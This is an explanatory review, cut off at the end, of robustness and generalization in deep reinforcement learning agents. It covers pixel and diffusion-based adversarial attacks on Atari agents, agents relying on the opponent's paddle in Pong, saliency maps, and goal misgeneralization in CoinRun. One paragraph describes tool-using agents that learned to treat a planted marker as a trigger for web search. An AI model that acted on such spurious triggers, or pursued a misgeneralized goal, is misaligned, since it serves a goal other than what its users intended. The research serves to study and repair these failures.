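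Li and colleagues argue that robustness needn't lower an agent's ordinary score. Zhang's three-state game has a trade-off because the adversary can disguise one situation as another that calls for a different action. A change of one brightness level rarely does this in Atari, because the ball still appears in the same place and the best action stays the same. Consistent with their argument, CAR-DQN scored 49,398 in ordinary Road Runner, more than the undefended agent. Extra training may explain part of the difference, since the defended agents started from a trained DQN and trained for another 4.5 million steps.

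Other defences tolerate larger changes. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) tested smoothed agents, which choose actions based on a network's responses to copies of the frame with random noise added. A smoothed agent built on SA-DQN scored 44,560 in ordinary Road Runner and 27,160 under attacks of 0.05, or nearly 13 brightness levels. The score of one built on a different defended network fell from 39,120 to 2,100.

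Researchers have also moved from guaranteeing single actions towards guaranteeing minimum scores, which Zhang and colleagues had considered impossible for most tasks. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) reviews methods that prove a lower bound on a policy's performance under attacks of a given size. The fast gradient sign method is also still used. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes an attack in which a trained agent picks the most damaging action for its victim, and the gradient method then finds pixel changes that make the victim take it.

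*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced SHIFT, the most destructive recent attack on these defences, which is not limited to small pixel changes. SHIFT generates realistic game frames with a diffusion model, a network that produces images by removing noise step by step. It steers the model towards frames that make the agent choose an action with a low value in the true situation. In Pong, SHIFT reduced the scores of SA-DQN and CAR-DQN to between −20 and −21 points, even when it altered only a quarter of the frames.

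DP-DQN is a defence that uses a diffusion model to clean up the image. In Freeway, it scored at least 28.5 points against older attacks that changed the image by up to 15 brightness levels. Two versions of the newer SHIFT attack lowered its score to 21.8 and 10.6.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the defences had looked strong because small pixel changes can barely alter what an image means. SHIFT does change the meaning. In a driving simulator, for example, it removed the pedestrians from a crosswalk, and a human driver shown that picture would drive on too. Such a change is possible even when the whole image scores as nearly identical, because an important object in an Atari game may cover only a few pixels. In Freeway, the frames from the milder version of SHIFT were 99.9 per cent similar to the true ones by one measure. SHIFT is a serious problem for anyone who has to trust a camera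 feed, but it is much weaker evidence of brittleness, because the agent may be responding sensibly to a false picture.

### Brightness, blur and one-pixel shifts

Ordinary changes to the image can hurt an agent's performance as much as computed ones. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) compared the two on agents trained with a version of DQN. The computed changes came from the Carlini–Wagner method, which searches for the smallest change that alters the agent's action. The ordinary changes required no knowledge of the network. The table gives average scores over ten runs.

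| Change to the image | Pong | Bank Heist | James Bond | River Raid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed (Carlini–Wagner) | −20.8 | 15 | 285 | 1,168 |
| Brightness and contrast | −21.0 | 17 | 45 | 744 |
| Blur | −21.0 | 18 | 190 | 820 |
| Rotation by 1.4 to 3 degrees | −20.6 | 2 | 190 | 873 |
| Shift by one or two pixels | −21.0 | 13 | 70 | 988 |
| Slight change of perspective | −20.9 | 1 | 75 | 486 |

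In Pong and Bank Heist, every change reduced the agent's score by more than 95 per cent. The losses Korkmaz reports for James Bond imply a normal score of about 520. The agent therefore kept over half of its score under the computed attack, but less than a seventh after a one-pixel shift. The network's convolutional filters evidently gave it little protection against the shift.

Not all of these changes are small. In River Raid, the brightness and contrast setting multiplies each pixel value by 2.4 and subtracts 275. If values run from 0 to 255, the darkest 45 per cent of the range turns black. Korkmaz also used different settings for each game, so the ordinary changes involved some selection, though far less than a search over every pixel. The one-pixel shift and the small rotations are more convincing examples.

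Korkmaz's more surprising claim is that agents trained to resist computed changes cope worse with ordinary changes than normally trained agents do. Her main evidence comes from varying the strength of each change. Raising the brightness by 3.1 to 20 levels made the performance of adversarially trained agents collapse almost totally but barely affected normally trained agents. She suggests that computed attacks mostly add fine-grained patterns, so training against them protects the agent from those patterns but leaves it more exposed to broad changes such as brightness.

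The results at the fixed settings in the table support the claim less strongly. Ordinary and adversarially trained agents both lost nearly all of their score under most of the changes. With blur in Bank Heist, SA-DQN lost only 0.3 per cent of its score, while the ordinary agent lost 98 per cent. Li and colleagues' scores also suggest that the effect of brightness depends on the game. Their attacks at 5/255 could have brightened the whole screen by five levels, and under them SA-DQN's score collapsed in Pong but remained mostly intact in Bank Heist. Korkmaz has shown that resistance to computed changes doesn't guarantee resistance to ordinary ones and can come with a new weakness, but not that adversarial training makes agents worse in general.

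Sun and colleagues found a similar result for a newer defence, DP-DQN. In Freeway, it scored 27.2 when they rotated the image by one degree and 26.8 when they shifted it by one pixel. Both scores are slightly lower than its scores under any of the small computed changes, but the agent still played reasonably well.

### Why computed changes say less about concepts

Marcus cited Huang and colleagues alongside the Breakout experiment, but computed changes are less direct evidence that an agent lacks a concept such as wall or paddle, partly because the weakness isn't specific to agents or games. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, traces it to the same vulnerability in networks trained with labelled examples, such as image classifiers. The linear example doesn't involve learning. Any sum of thousands of small terms will change a lot if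 someone pushes every term in the same direction.

An attack also measures only the worst case, because it searches for a change that makes the agent fail. Nobody has put human players through an equivalent search, since researchers can calculate a network's gradients but not a person's. Freeway with the cars stopped allows a fairer comparison, because agents and people face the same simple change.

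The success of the defences is another reason not to treat failure under attack as proof that the ordinary agent lacks concepts such as ball and paddle. SA-DQN and CAR-DQN keep nearly all of their scores at 1/255 because their training penalises unstable outputs, though nothing in that training teaches them what a ball or a paddle is for. By the same reasoning, their success would suggest that the penalty had supplied those concepts. The attacks probably measure how stable the network's outputs are, which an agent needs to use a concept reliably but can have without the concept.

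## What agents rely on, and why training leads them to it

A drop in score shows that an agent depended on something in the original game, but not what it was. Researchers have come closest to identifying the cue in Pong, a simple version of table tennis. Each player moves a paddle up and down one side of the screen and tries to hit the ball past the opponent. The agent controls the right paddle and the game controls the left. The first to 21 points wins. The agent's score is its points minus the opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21.

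### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, the opponent moves up when the ball is above its paddle and down when the ball is below, with a slight delay, so the ball's height can be estimated from the paddle's. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, recorded both heights during 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 0.996, where 1 would be perfect.

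They noticed the cue because they were building agents whose decisions people can read. These agents, called SCoBots, receive a list of objects and their positions, calculate relations such as the distance between two objects, and choose an action with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about those numbers. In one Pong position the researchers examined, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The SCoBot had the ball's position as a number, so trouble finding the ball in an image can't explain its choice of cue. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the paddle was the more dependable signal because the ball flickers on the screen.

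They then made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. Pixel agents trained with PPO averaged 16.4 points in ordinary Pong, better than the human reference score of 14.6. With the opponent hidden, both these agents and the SCoBots fell to about the level of random play, which scores −20.7 in the ordinary game. DQN agents had similar drops. The altered game is still playable, since SCoBots trained without any information about the opponent did well in both versions.

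Hiding the opponent also makes the picture unfamiliar, though, which Gamrian and Goldberg had found can ruin an agent's play by itself. LazyEnemy, a variation described by Blüml and colleagues, largely avoids this problem. One byte of the console's memory stores the ball's horizontal speed, and a positive value means that the ball is moving towards the agent. While the value is positive, the program keeps resetting the opponent's vertical position to its previous value, so the opponent stands still until the agent returns the ball, and then starts following it again. Every object looks the same as before, and the opponent's position can't affect a ball that is already on its way to the agent.

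The table gives their scores for six pixel agents, averaged over the middle half of the results.

| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six agents went from winning to losing badly. A score of −15 corresponds to a defeat by 21 points to 6.

IMPALA lost little or nothing, since the uncertainty ranges around its two scores overlap. So training in Pong doesn't always produce this weakness. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's V-trace correction, its more varied experience or its smoother updates may help it generalise, but they didn't test these explanations. Its larger network is another possible explanation. The paper's main text says that PPO used DQN's small network, but its appendix describes one like IMPALA's. If the appendix is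 right, a similar network didn't protect PPO.

The scores also leave some doubt about what the pixel agents were doing. An opponent that stands still while the ball approaches the agent was new to them, and they may have responded badly because the situation was unfamiliar. A better test would check whether the agent moves its paddle to the height of the stationary opponent or of the ball. The decision tree answers this only for the SCoBot.

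There had been earlier signs of the problem, which Delfosse and colleagues call "previously unknown". In *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, Neuwirth and Riley (2021) built their own Pong for an exhibit in which visitors would play against an agent. They trained small networks against two kinds of opponent. One followed the ball constantly, as in the Atari game. The other, much like LazyEnemy, followed the ball only as it approached the opponent's side and moved at random while it travelled towards the agent.

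Against the opponent that always followed the ball, agents often reached 21 points after about 6,000 rounds of training. Against the less predictable opponent, the basic agent never got above 15 points in 10,000 rounds. But when the successful agents faced that second opponent or a person, they played no better than random. Neuwirth and Riley suspected that the agents were using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. They didn't test this directly, but the agents learned much faster when this cue was available, which suggests why training would favour it.

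### What a saliency map measures

A common way to find out what a network responds to is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence its output. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017), the method is to blur one small patch of the current frame and measure how much the agent's preferences change:

S = ½ · ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖².

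Here, I is the original image, I′ is the image with the blurred patch, and u is the list of numbers that the network turns into action probabilities. Suppose these numbers are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 for three actions, and blurring the ball changes them to 1.4, 1.8 and 0.5. The patch's score is ½ × (0.6² + 0.8²) = 0.5. The program repeats this at every fifth pixel across and down, and colours the image according to the scores.

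To check that the method could expose a bad cue, Greydanus and colleagues added a few pixels at the top of the screen that revealed the move a strong agent would make, and trained networks to predict that move. Control networks got random pixels in the same place. The two kinds of agent looked alike in play, but the maps showed that only the first kind depended on the added pixels. When 31 students watched the agents play Breakout, 35 per cent picked the control agent as the more robust one from video alone, and 58 per cent did with the maps.

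The importance maps for Pong were misleading because they showed which objects the agents used, but not how. Delfosse and colleagues' maps for their PPO and DQN agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which a good player also watches in order to aim the ball where the opponent can't reach it. But the maps would highlight the opponent's paddle whether an agent was aiming past it or using it to work out the ball's height. The planted pixels were easier to interpret because they had only one possible use and nothing else occupied their part of the screen.

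Greydanus and colleagues studied an A3C agent that won at Pong over 95 per cent of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. As the ball approached, a saliency map showed the agent attending to almost nothing but its own paddle. They concluded that the agent was using a precise series of moves that worked because the game was so predictable, and that it had overfit to this one opponent.

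The conclusion about overfitting fits the later results, but the map alone is weak evidence for it. The agent had a memory, and the method blurs only the current frame, so the agent might have followed the ball in earlier frames and remembered its path. Consistent with this explanation, when the researchers weakened the memory slightly, the agent's preferences changed most just before the ball reached the paddle, though they call their findings about memory preliminary.

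### Testing the map by changing the game

A saliency map suggests an explanation that researchers can test by changing the game, but they have rarely done so. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that relied on saliency maps. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

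Atrey and colleagues ran such tests on A2C agents, using rebuilt Atari games whose contents they could edit. In Amidar, where the player covers the lines of a grid, the maps often highlighted the score display as strongly as the player. The display does not affect the game, but enemies move on a fixed schedule, so an agent that always takes the same route will always have the same score at the same point. It could therefore use the displayed score to choose its next move.

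They tested this idea by changing only the number on the screen. In different runs, they froze it, counted it down from 3,000, reset it every few steps or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected the agent's reward, usually because it died earlier, so the agent did depend on the number. The resets and random numbers did the most harm. However, the number's saliency followed almost the same course in every run. The saliency map had correctly identified a cue the agent used, but it didn't show whether the agent was using it well or badly.

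They also examined the tunnel in Breakout, which Marcus had criticised. In one frame, the saliency map strongly highlighted a gap in the bricks, which seems to suggest that the agent aims at tunnels. If it does, the highlighting should move with the gap. But when they shifted the bricks sideways or reflected the scene, the strength of the highlighting changed depending on where the gap was. They took this as evidence that the agent doesn't aim at every possible tunnel. The evidence would be stronger if they had measured where the agent sent the ball, because their Amidar test had shown that saliency doesn't always match behaviour.

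### Features inside a CoinRun agent

Researchers can also look for the features a network computes, instead of the pixels it responds to. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this in *Understanding RL Vision* with an agent trained on CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. A program can generate as many levels of the game as researchers want.

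They combined the outputs of one layer into a small number of features and calculated how much each raised or lowered the network's estimate of future reward. Several features matched recognizable objects, such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws. To test these labels, they edited the network's weights to make it blind to one kind of object. An agent blinded to buzzsaws ran into buzzsaws far more often, while its other failures hardly changed.

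This is better evidence than a saliency map, because researchers predicted that the edit would cause a specific mistake and the agent then made it. It also supports Dietterich's reply to Marcus that networks learn representations as well as mappings. But it doesn't establish what the agent is trying to reach. Later agents ran past a coin that researchers had moved.

Networks trained on fewer levels had features that were harder to interpret, and they did worse on new levels. Hilton and colleagues proposed that a network develops interpretable features only if its training is varied enough to require them. Ordinary Pong has one opponent and one layout, so it offers very little variety.

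### Two cues that always agree

If the paddle and the ball always indicate the same move, the reward doesn't favour either one. But training may still do so, as a small linear model illustrates. Let b be the ball's height above the middle of the screen, which is also where the agent's paddle should go. The model has two inputs. The ball supplies the value b, and the opponent's paddle supplies 4b, a stronger signal because the paddle is larger. The model predicts

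w₁ · b + w₂ · 4b,

which is correct for every b as long as w₁ + 4w₂ = 1. The weights (1, 0) use only the ball, (0, 1/4) use only the paddle, and there are infinitely many mixtures.

Suppose training starts with both weights at zero and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the squared error. Each adjustment is proportional to the current error times the input. The paddle's input is four times as large, so its weight always grows four times as fast, and w₂ = 4w₁ throughout. Training stops when the prediction is right:

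w₁ + 4 · (4w₁) = 17w₁ = 1,

which gives the weights (1/17, 4/17). The ball then contributes b/17 to the prediction, and the paddle contributes 4 × 4b/17 = 16b/17. The model makes no errors in training but gets 16/17 of its answer from the paddle.

If the opponent's paddle freezes in the middle of the screen, its signal is zero and the prediction drops to b/17. For a ball 34 pixels above the middle, the model moves the agent's paddle up 2 pixels.

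This outcome follows from a general result noted by Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*. Training a linear model in this way from zero weights leads to the correct solution with the smallest weights. Here the squares of the two weights add up to 1 for the solution a person would want, which uses only the ball, but to 0.0625 if the model uses only the paddle and 0.0588 for the mixture.

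The calculation also suggests that strengthening the ball's signal might help. If the signal were three times as strong, the ball's share of the prediction would rise from 1/17 (6 per cent) to 9/25 (36 per cent). Neuwirth and Riley did something similar when they enlarged the ball from 2 pixels across to 6. The resulting agent beat all their other agents and could compete with a person, although a bigger ball may also just be easier to track.

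The example is much simpler than real training. A real agent has to find the ball and the paddle among thousands of pixels, using a nonlinear network that starts from random weights. Nobody tells it the correct height. It learns from points that arrive many moves later, and its own mistakes affect which situations it practises. It also has a good reason to watch the opponent, because it can then aim past it.

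The ball and paddle do not agree perfectly in the real game either. Suppose the ball's signal is exact and the paddle's has just enough random error to give a correlation of 0.996 between the two. The best solution is then to use only the ball, and the model would reach it with unlimited training. But the model first learns something close to the mixture above, which reduces its squared error to about 0.7 per cent of the starting value. It then shifts from the mixture to the ball alone about 2,300 times more slowly than it learned in the first stage. A few disagreements between the cues may therefore do very little to change what an agent relies on.

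### Cues that track progress

Song and colleagues call this kind of failure observational overfitting. An agent overfits in this way if it relies on parts of the image that have no bearing on how the game works. They write the image for level θ as

o = h(f(s), g_θ(s)),

where s is the true state of the game. The function f draws what matters in every level, such as the player and the enemies. The function g_θ draws what differs between levels, such as the scenery, and h combines the two into one picture. Within a single level, the agent can often work out the state from either part. It could take any fraction α of its decision from f and the rest from g_θ and earn the same reward. Only α = 1 is sure to work in a new level.

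Their example from a real game is Sonic the Hedgehog, in which the agent earned reward for moving right. They trained agents on 47 levels and tested them on 11 others. Saliency maps highlighted the timer and score display in the corner, so they trained an agent that saw only this display. It still reached 5,000 points, the score at which they stopped training the ordinary agents. The display was enough because the game is so predictable. If the agent always makes the same moves, the timer indicates its position in the level.

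The researchers then covered the display during training. The average score on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with DQN's network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with IMPALA's. Scores typically varied by 40 points between training runs. The display had therefore lowered scores somewhat, but most of the difficulty with new levels remained. The maps had also highlighted clouds and background textures, which move backwards as the character runs forwards and so also indicate its progress.

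The researchers used the saliency map well. They used it to find a possible cue, then tested that cue by removing everything else and, separately, by removing only the cue.

The type of network also matters. In another test, Song and colleagues used a simple control problem instead of a game and showed networks only the level-specific part of the image, so they could succeed only by memorising each level. DQN's network could memorise 30 levels but not 50. IMPALA's could memorise 2 but not 5, and a larger version of it couldn't memorise even 2. The networks that memorised least also coped best with new levels in CoinRun. These results make the network a more plausible explanation for IMPALA's result in Pong, though nobody appears to have tested that directly. They also suggest that a bigger network isn't necessarily more prone to memorising.

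*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes a similar problem outside games, in agents trained by reinforcement learning to answer questions with tools. The agents had to search the web for factual questions and run Python code for mathematical ones. During training, the researchers attached an irrelevant marker, a pair of empty answer tags, to the factual questions. The agents learned which tool suited each kind of question, but also to associate the marker with searching. When the researchers added the marker to a mathematical question, the agents searched the web instead of running code.

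The paper measures this reliance by comparing the error rate in the worst group of questions with the average error rate. In an invented example, 95 per cent of the mathematical questions have no marker and the agent gets 2 per cent of them wrong, while the other 5 per cent have the marker and it gets 80 per cent of them wrong. Its average error rate is only about 6 per cent, but its error rate in the worst group is 74 percentage points higher. A high average score in ordinary Pong can likewise hide reliance on the paddle.

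### Memorised moves and sticky controls

Machado and colleagues' sticky controls counter reliance on memorised moves or a timer by sometimes repeating the agent's previous action. With a 25 per cent chance of repetition, an agent following a sequence with 20 changes of action has a 0.3 per cent chance (0.75²⁰) of making them all on time. After a late move, the character is no longer where the sequence requires it to be, and the timer no longer reliably indicates its position.

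Sticky controls require an agent to respond to the screen at every step, but they do much less to stop it relying on a cue like the opponent's paddle. The opponent follows the ball no matter which of the agent's moves the console repeats, so the cue remains as reliable as before. Delfosse and colleagues and Blüml and colleagues trained their Pong agents with a 25 per cent chance of repetition, and most of the agents still failed when the opponent disappeared or stood still. These later failures are therefore unlikely to come from a fixed series of moves, which was the explanation Greydanus and colleagues gave for their own agent.

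### Uncertainty that training hides

Variety in training can stop an agent from relying on a false cue, but an agent trained on a limited number of levels can still do poorly on new ones. Song and colleagues trained 16 network designs on 100 levels of CoinRun. All scored 9 or 10 out of 10 on those levels, but only 2.5 to 6.5 on new ones.

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that limited training can make a fully visible game behave like one with hidden information. In many games, the screen shows everything a player needs to know. If the player also knows how the game works in every level, standard theory guarantees that always choosing one particular action in each situation is as good as any other way of playing, so there is no need to gather information or hedge. An agent that has practised on 100 levels lacks that knowledge. It has to guess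 how a new level works, and several different guesses may fit everything it has experienced, so it is as if part of the level were hidden. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues call this problem an epistemic POMDP. "Epistemic" means that the uncertainty lies in the agent's knowledge, and a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is the standard model of a game in which the player can't observe everything.

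An invented game shows why this changes the best way to play. Each level has two doors, and a symbol on the wall indicates which one leads to the exit. The player loses a point for each wrong choice and can try up to 20 times. In training, the agent memorises what each symbol means. It then meets a new symbol that has a 60 per cent chance of meaning "left", based on its resemblance to the old ones.

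If the agent always picks the likelier door, it gets out at once in 60 per cent of such levels. In the other 40 per cent it tries the wrong door 20 times, which loses it an average of 0.4 × 20 = 8 points per level. An agent with a memory would try the left door first and switch to the right door if that failed, losing only 0.4 points on average. Even without a memory, an agent that chose at random each time, going left about 55 per cent of the time, would lose about one point on average.

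The training levels don't teach the agent to hesitate or try the other door when it can't identify a symbol. It can identify every symbol in those levels, so doing either would only lose it points. The more fully it masters them, the less it gains from being ready to try alternatives. Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a game where the agent had to keep guessing what a picture showed until it was right. On new pictures, ordinary agents tended to repeat the same wrong guess, even though trying the other answers would have ended the game sooner.

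Training against a single Pong opponent doesn't teach the agent whether to follow the opponent's paddle or the ball if the two stop moving together. A person who had learned to follow the paddle would probably notice the mistake after losing a few points to LazyEnemy and switch to the ball. A DQN agent with fixed weights can't do this, because it remembers only its last four frames. If the same four frames come up again after it has lost ten points, it rates every action exactly as it did before.

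## What different training and different inputs can repair

A remedy can reveal the cause of a failure. If agents stop failing after training on more levels, they probably lacked varied training. If they succeed when given a list of objects instead of an image, the difficulty lay in finding the objects in the image. Gamrian and Goldberg's Breakout agent recovered once its frames looked familiar again, and adversarial training protects agents against tiny computed changes to the image, but both remedies deal only with the image. Others change what the agent trains on or replace the image with another kind of input.

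### More levels to practise on

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues created the game CoinRun for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to find out how many levels an agent must train on before it can play new ones. Hilton and colleagues later studied the same game. The character starts at the far left, the coin lies at the far right, and only the coin earns a reward.

The researchers used PPO to train agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. They trained one more agent on an unlimited supply, and it saw about 2 million different levels. Each agent trained for 256 million steps and then played new levels from the same generator without further training. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five training runs, for DQN's small network and IMPALA's larger one.

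| Training levels | DQN's network, training levels | DQN's network, new levels | IMPALA's network, training levels | IMPALA's network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Agents trained on 100 levels solved nearly all of them but failed a third of the new ones. With 16,000 training levels, the gap between training and new levels almost disappeared. The small network's score on its own training levels fell from 99.5 to 89.2 per cent as the number of levels grew, which suggests it had been memorising individual levels and could no longer do so.

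The algorithm, the reward and the kind of image were the same throughout, so the agents failed new levels because their training had been too narrow. They needed a lot of training, however. Cobbe and colleagues write that people transfer easily between levels like these, although they didn't test any people.

The number of levels needed depends on the game. In randomly generated mazes, agents trained on 16,000 levels solved 87 per cent of new ones, and training on 64,000 levels reduced the gap between training and new levels to about one percentage point. In a harder version of CoinRun with coins scattered around each level, agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 points on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. With unlimited levels, the averages were 16.0 and 15.9. More variety also improved the training score, perhaps because the easier levels taught skills that the harder ones required.

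Cobbe and colleagues also tested ways to improve play on new levels while training on a fixed set of 500. Dropout, L2 regularization, batch normalization (which rescales the values inside the network) and covering parts of the image with coloured rectangles all helped. Combining three of them helped only slightly more than using one, so they may all address the same weakness. Replacing some of the agent's moves with random ones helped more than any of these, though those agents also had up to twice as much training. Random moves probably take the agent to places it would otherwise never visit.

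*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extended the approach to Procgen, a collection of games with generated levels. It recommends training on 500 levels of each game and testing on others. Agents overfitted heavily in most of the games. In some, training and test scores were close only because the agents played badly on both sets of levels.

All these tests draw the new levels from the same generator as the training levels. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) found that training on generated levels can overcome overfitting to particular levels, but that agents may then overfit to the generator. Agents can still use anything that every generated level has in common as a shortcut, such as the coin's position at the far right in CoinRun.

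### Running past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on ordinary CoinRun levels and then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still dodged monsters and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the changed game but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward was for.

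An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often, so the success rate alone is misleading. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper about a method for correcting the problem, reports that an agent trained on 100,000 ordinary levels collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels. A baseline agent, included to show how often a player gets the coin in passing, collected it in 55.50 per cent. The paper suggests that the trained agent did slightly better only because it avoided hazards more successfully. It had not learned to look for the coin, because going to the end had worked in every training level.

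Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made agents far more likely to go for it. By the 2023 figures, an agent that ignored the coin would miss it in about 41 per cent of those levels, and so lose less than 1 per cent of the total reward (0.02 × 0.41 = 0.8 per cent). *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that agents also learned to collect coins anywhere when the coin's position varied only within the last fifth of the level during training.

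The same remedy worked less well in a maze game where the agent had to reach a piece of cheese. Agents trained with the cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large, possibly because going to the corner still brings the agent close to the cheese, so the habit does little harm.

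In another maze, the researchers rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. This is hardly a mistake, because nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered, and a person with only that experience would also have to guess.

Another game shows that the two cues need not agree perfectly during training. The agent collects keys and uses each one to open a chest, and only opening chests earns a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest.

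### Skill without the right goal

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization in a way that excludes agents that simply fall apart. They compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes through the changed game:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over policies d that pursue no goal

Here η is the prior probability of each goal or policy. If the agent earns little reward but p_agt is larger than p_dev on average, the agent seems to be pursuing a wrong goal. If p_dev is larger, the agent has lost its skill.

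The researchers calculated both numbers in a small grid world as negative logarithms, so a lower number means a more probable path. One policy walked to the goal's old position. Its numbers were 14.1 with a goal and 30 without one, so this was a case of goal misgeneralization. Another policy got stuck when its starting point moved, and its numbers were 72 with a goal and 69 without one. The calculation is too large for a real video game, so researchers have to judge from the agent's behaviour there.

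The CoinRun agents also lacked a single consistent goal. PPO trains one part of the network to choose moves and another to estimate future reward. The first part had learned to go right, while the second had learned to associate the wall at the end of the level with reward. In a comparison of 950 images, the reward estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the character pass through the wall, the estimate was highest just before it, but the agent kept running right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there.

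Goal misgeneralization is a different failure from the one in Breakout, where decorations on the screen left the agent unable to play. Training on more levels gave the CoinRun agents skills that worked in new levels, but the agents learned the right goal only when the coin's position also varied. This fits Marcus's older argument that networks can't go beyond the range of their training examples, though a few well-chosen examples can greatly extend that range.

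### Varying the picture

Researchers can also vary the training images without making new levels, a method called data augmentation. They crop, shift or recolour each frame, or blend another image into it, and train the agent to play as before. The coloured rectangles in CoinRun are one example.

In 2020, Michael Laskin and colleagues showed with RAD that even simple alterations make agents more robust. Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues compared ten methods on five Procgen games in *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and RAD was still among the best in one of them, Jumper.

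Strong alterations to training images can make Q-learning unstable. Nicklas Hansen and colleagues addressed this problem in 2021 with SVEA. Park and colleagues tested agents on six control tasks with unfamiliar visuals, where SVEA averaged 726 out of 1,000 points. DrQ-v2, a related agent whose training images are only shifted slightly, averaged 626.

Augmentation gives the agent information that the reward doesn't, namely that the right move stays the same when the picture is altered. People supply this information by choosing the alterations, and they can choose badly. Random recolouring would be harmful in Road Fighter, for example, where a car's colour determines whether the player should hit it. Augmentation also can't separate two cues that stay together in every altered image. For example, shifting or recolouring a frame of Pong leaves the opponent's paddle level with the ball.

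### Noise in the network's internal code

Zelezetsky and colleagues vary the encoder's output for each image rather than the image itself. This output, called the latent code, is usually a list of 256 numbers in their agents. The team wanted to know how the code changes when only the look of a game changes.

They trained an agent on LSP-Env, a simple platform game they built, and recorded its codes for many frames. The character's position and the terrain varied between frames, but the game's look did not. In a principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, one direction accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in the codes, and ten directions accounted for more than 88 per cent.

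The researchers then kept the state of the game fixed and changed only its appearance. They measured how much of the shift in the average code lay along the ten main directions:

share = (Δμ₁² + … + Δμ₁₀²) / (Δμ₁² + … + Δμ₂₅₆²),

where Δμᵢ is the shift along direction i. The share was 87.5 per cent for new backgrounds, 96.1 per cent when figures resembling the character appeared, and 85.2 per cent when the character's own look changed.

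An unfamiliar background therefore mostly changes the network's code in ways that it already varied during training, but pushes the values into ranges that were rare. The layers that choose the action then receive codes that they rarely received during training. The percentages slightly overstate this finding because the measure squares the distances. With new backgrounds, the shift outside the ten directions was more than a third as long as the shift along them. A network that encodes nearly everything along ten directions may also encode almost any new image that way, however little it resembles a familiar one.

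The team's remedy, Latent Space Perturbation (LSP), adds noise along the main directions during training:

1. At regular intervals, the program collects codes from recent frames and uses PCA to find the main directions vᵢ and the variance λᵢ along each.
2. It picks a strength pᵢ between zero and a set maximum and calculates the size of the noise, ηᵢ = pᵢ√λᵢ.
3. In each training update, it turns the frame into its code z and adds the noise, giving ẑ = z + Σ ηᵢεᵢvᵢ, where each εᵢ is a random number from a standard bell curve.
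4. The remaining layers choose an action from ẑ instead of z, and training continues as usual.

The noise in each direction is proportional to how much the code normally varies in that direction. At a strength of 0.9, a direction with a standard deviation of 2 gets noise of typical size 1.8, and a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1 gets noise of typical size 0.09. The program adds no noise when the finished agent plays.

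In LSP-Env, a maximum noise strength of about 0.9 worked best; weaker noise had too little effect, and stronger noise disrupted play. Adding the same amount of noise in every direction gave worse results than adding none, which the researchers take as evidence that the choice of directions matters. But that test also added noise to parts of the code that had barely varied in training, so the amount of noise, rather than its direction, may have caused the harm.

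### What the noise improved

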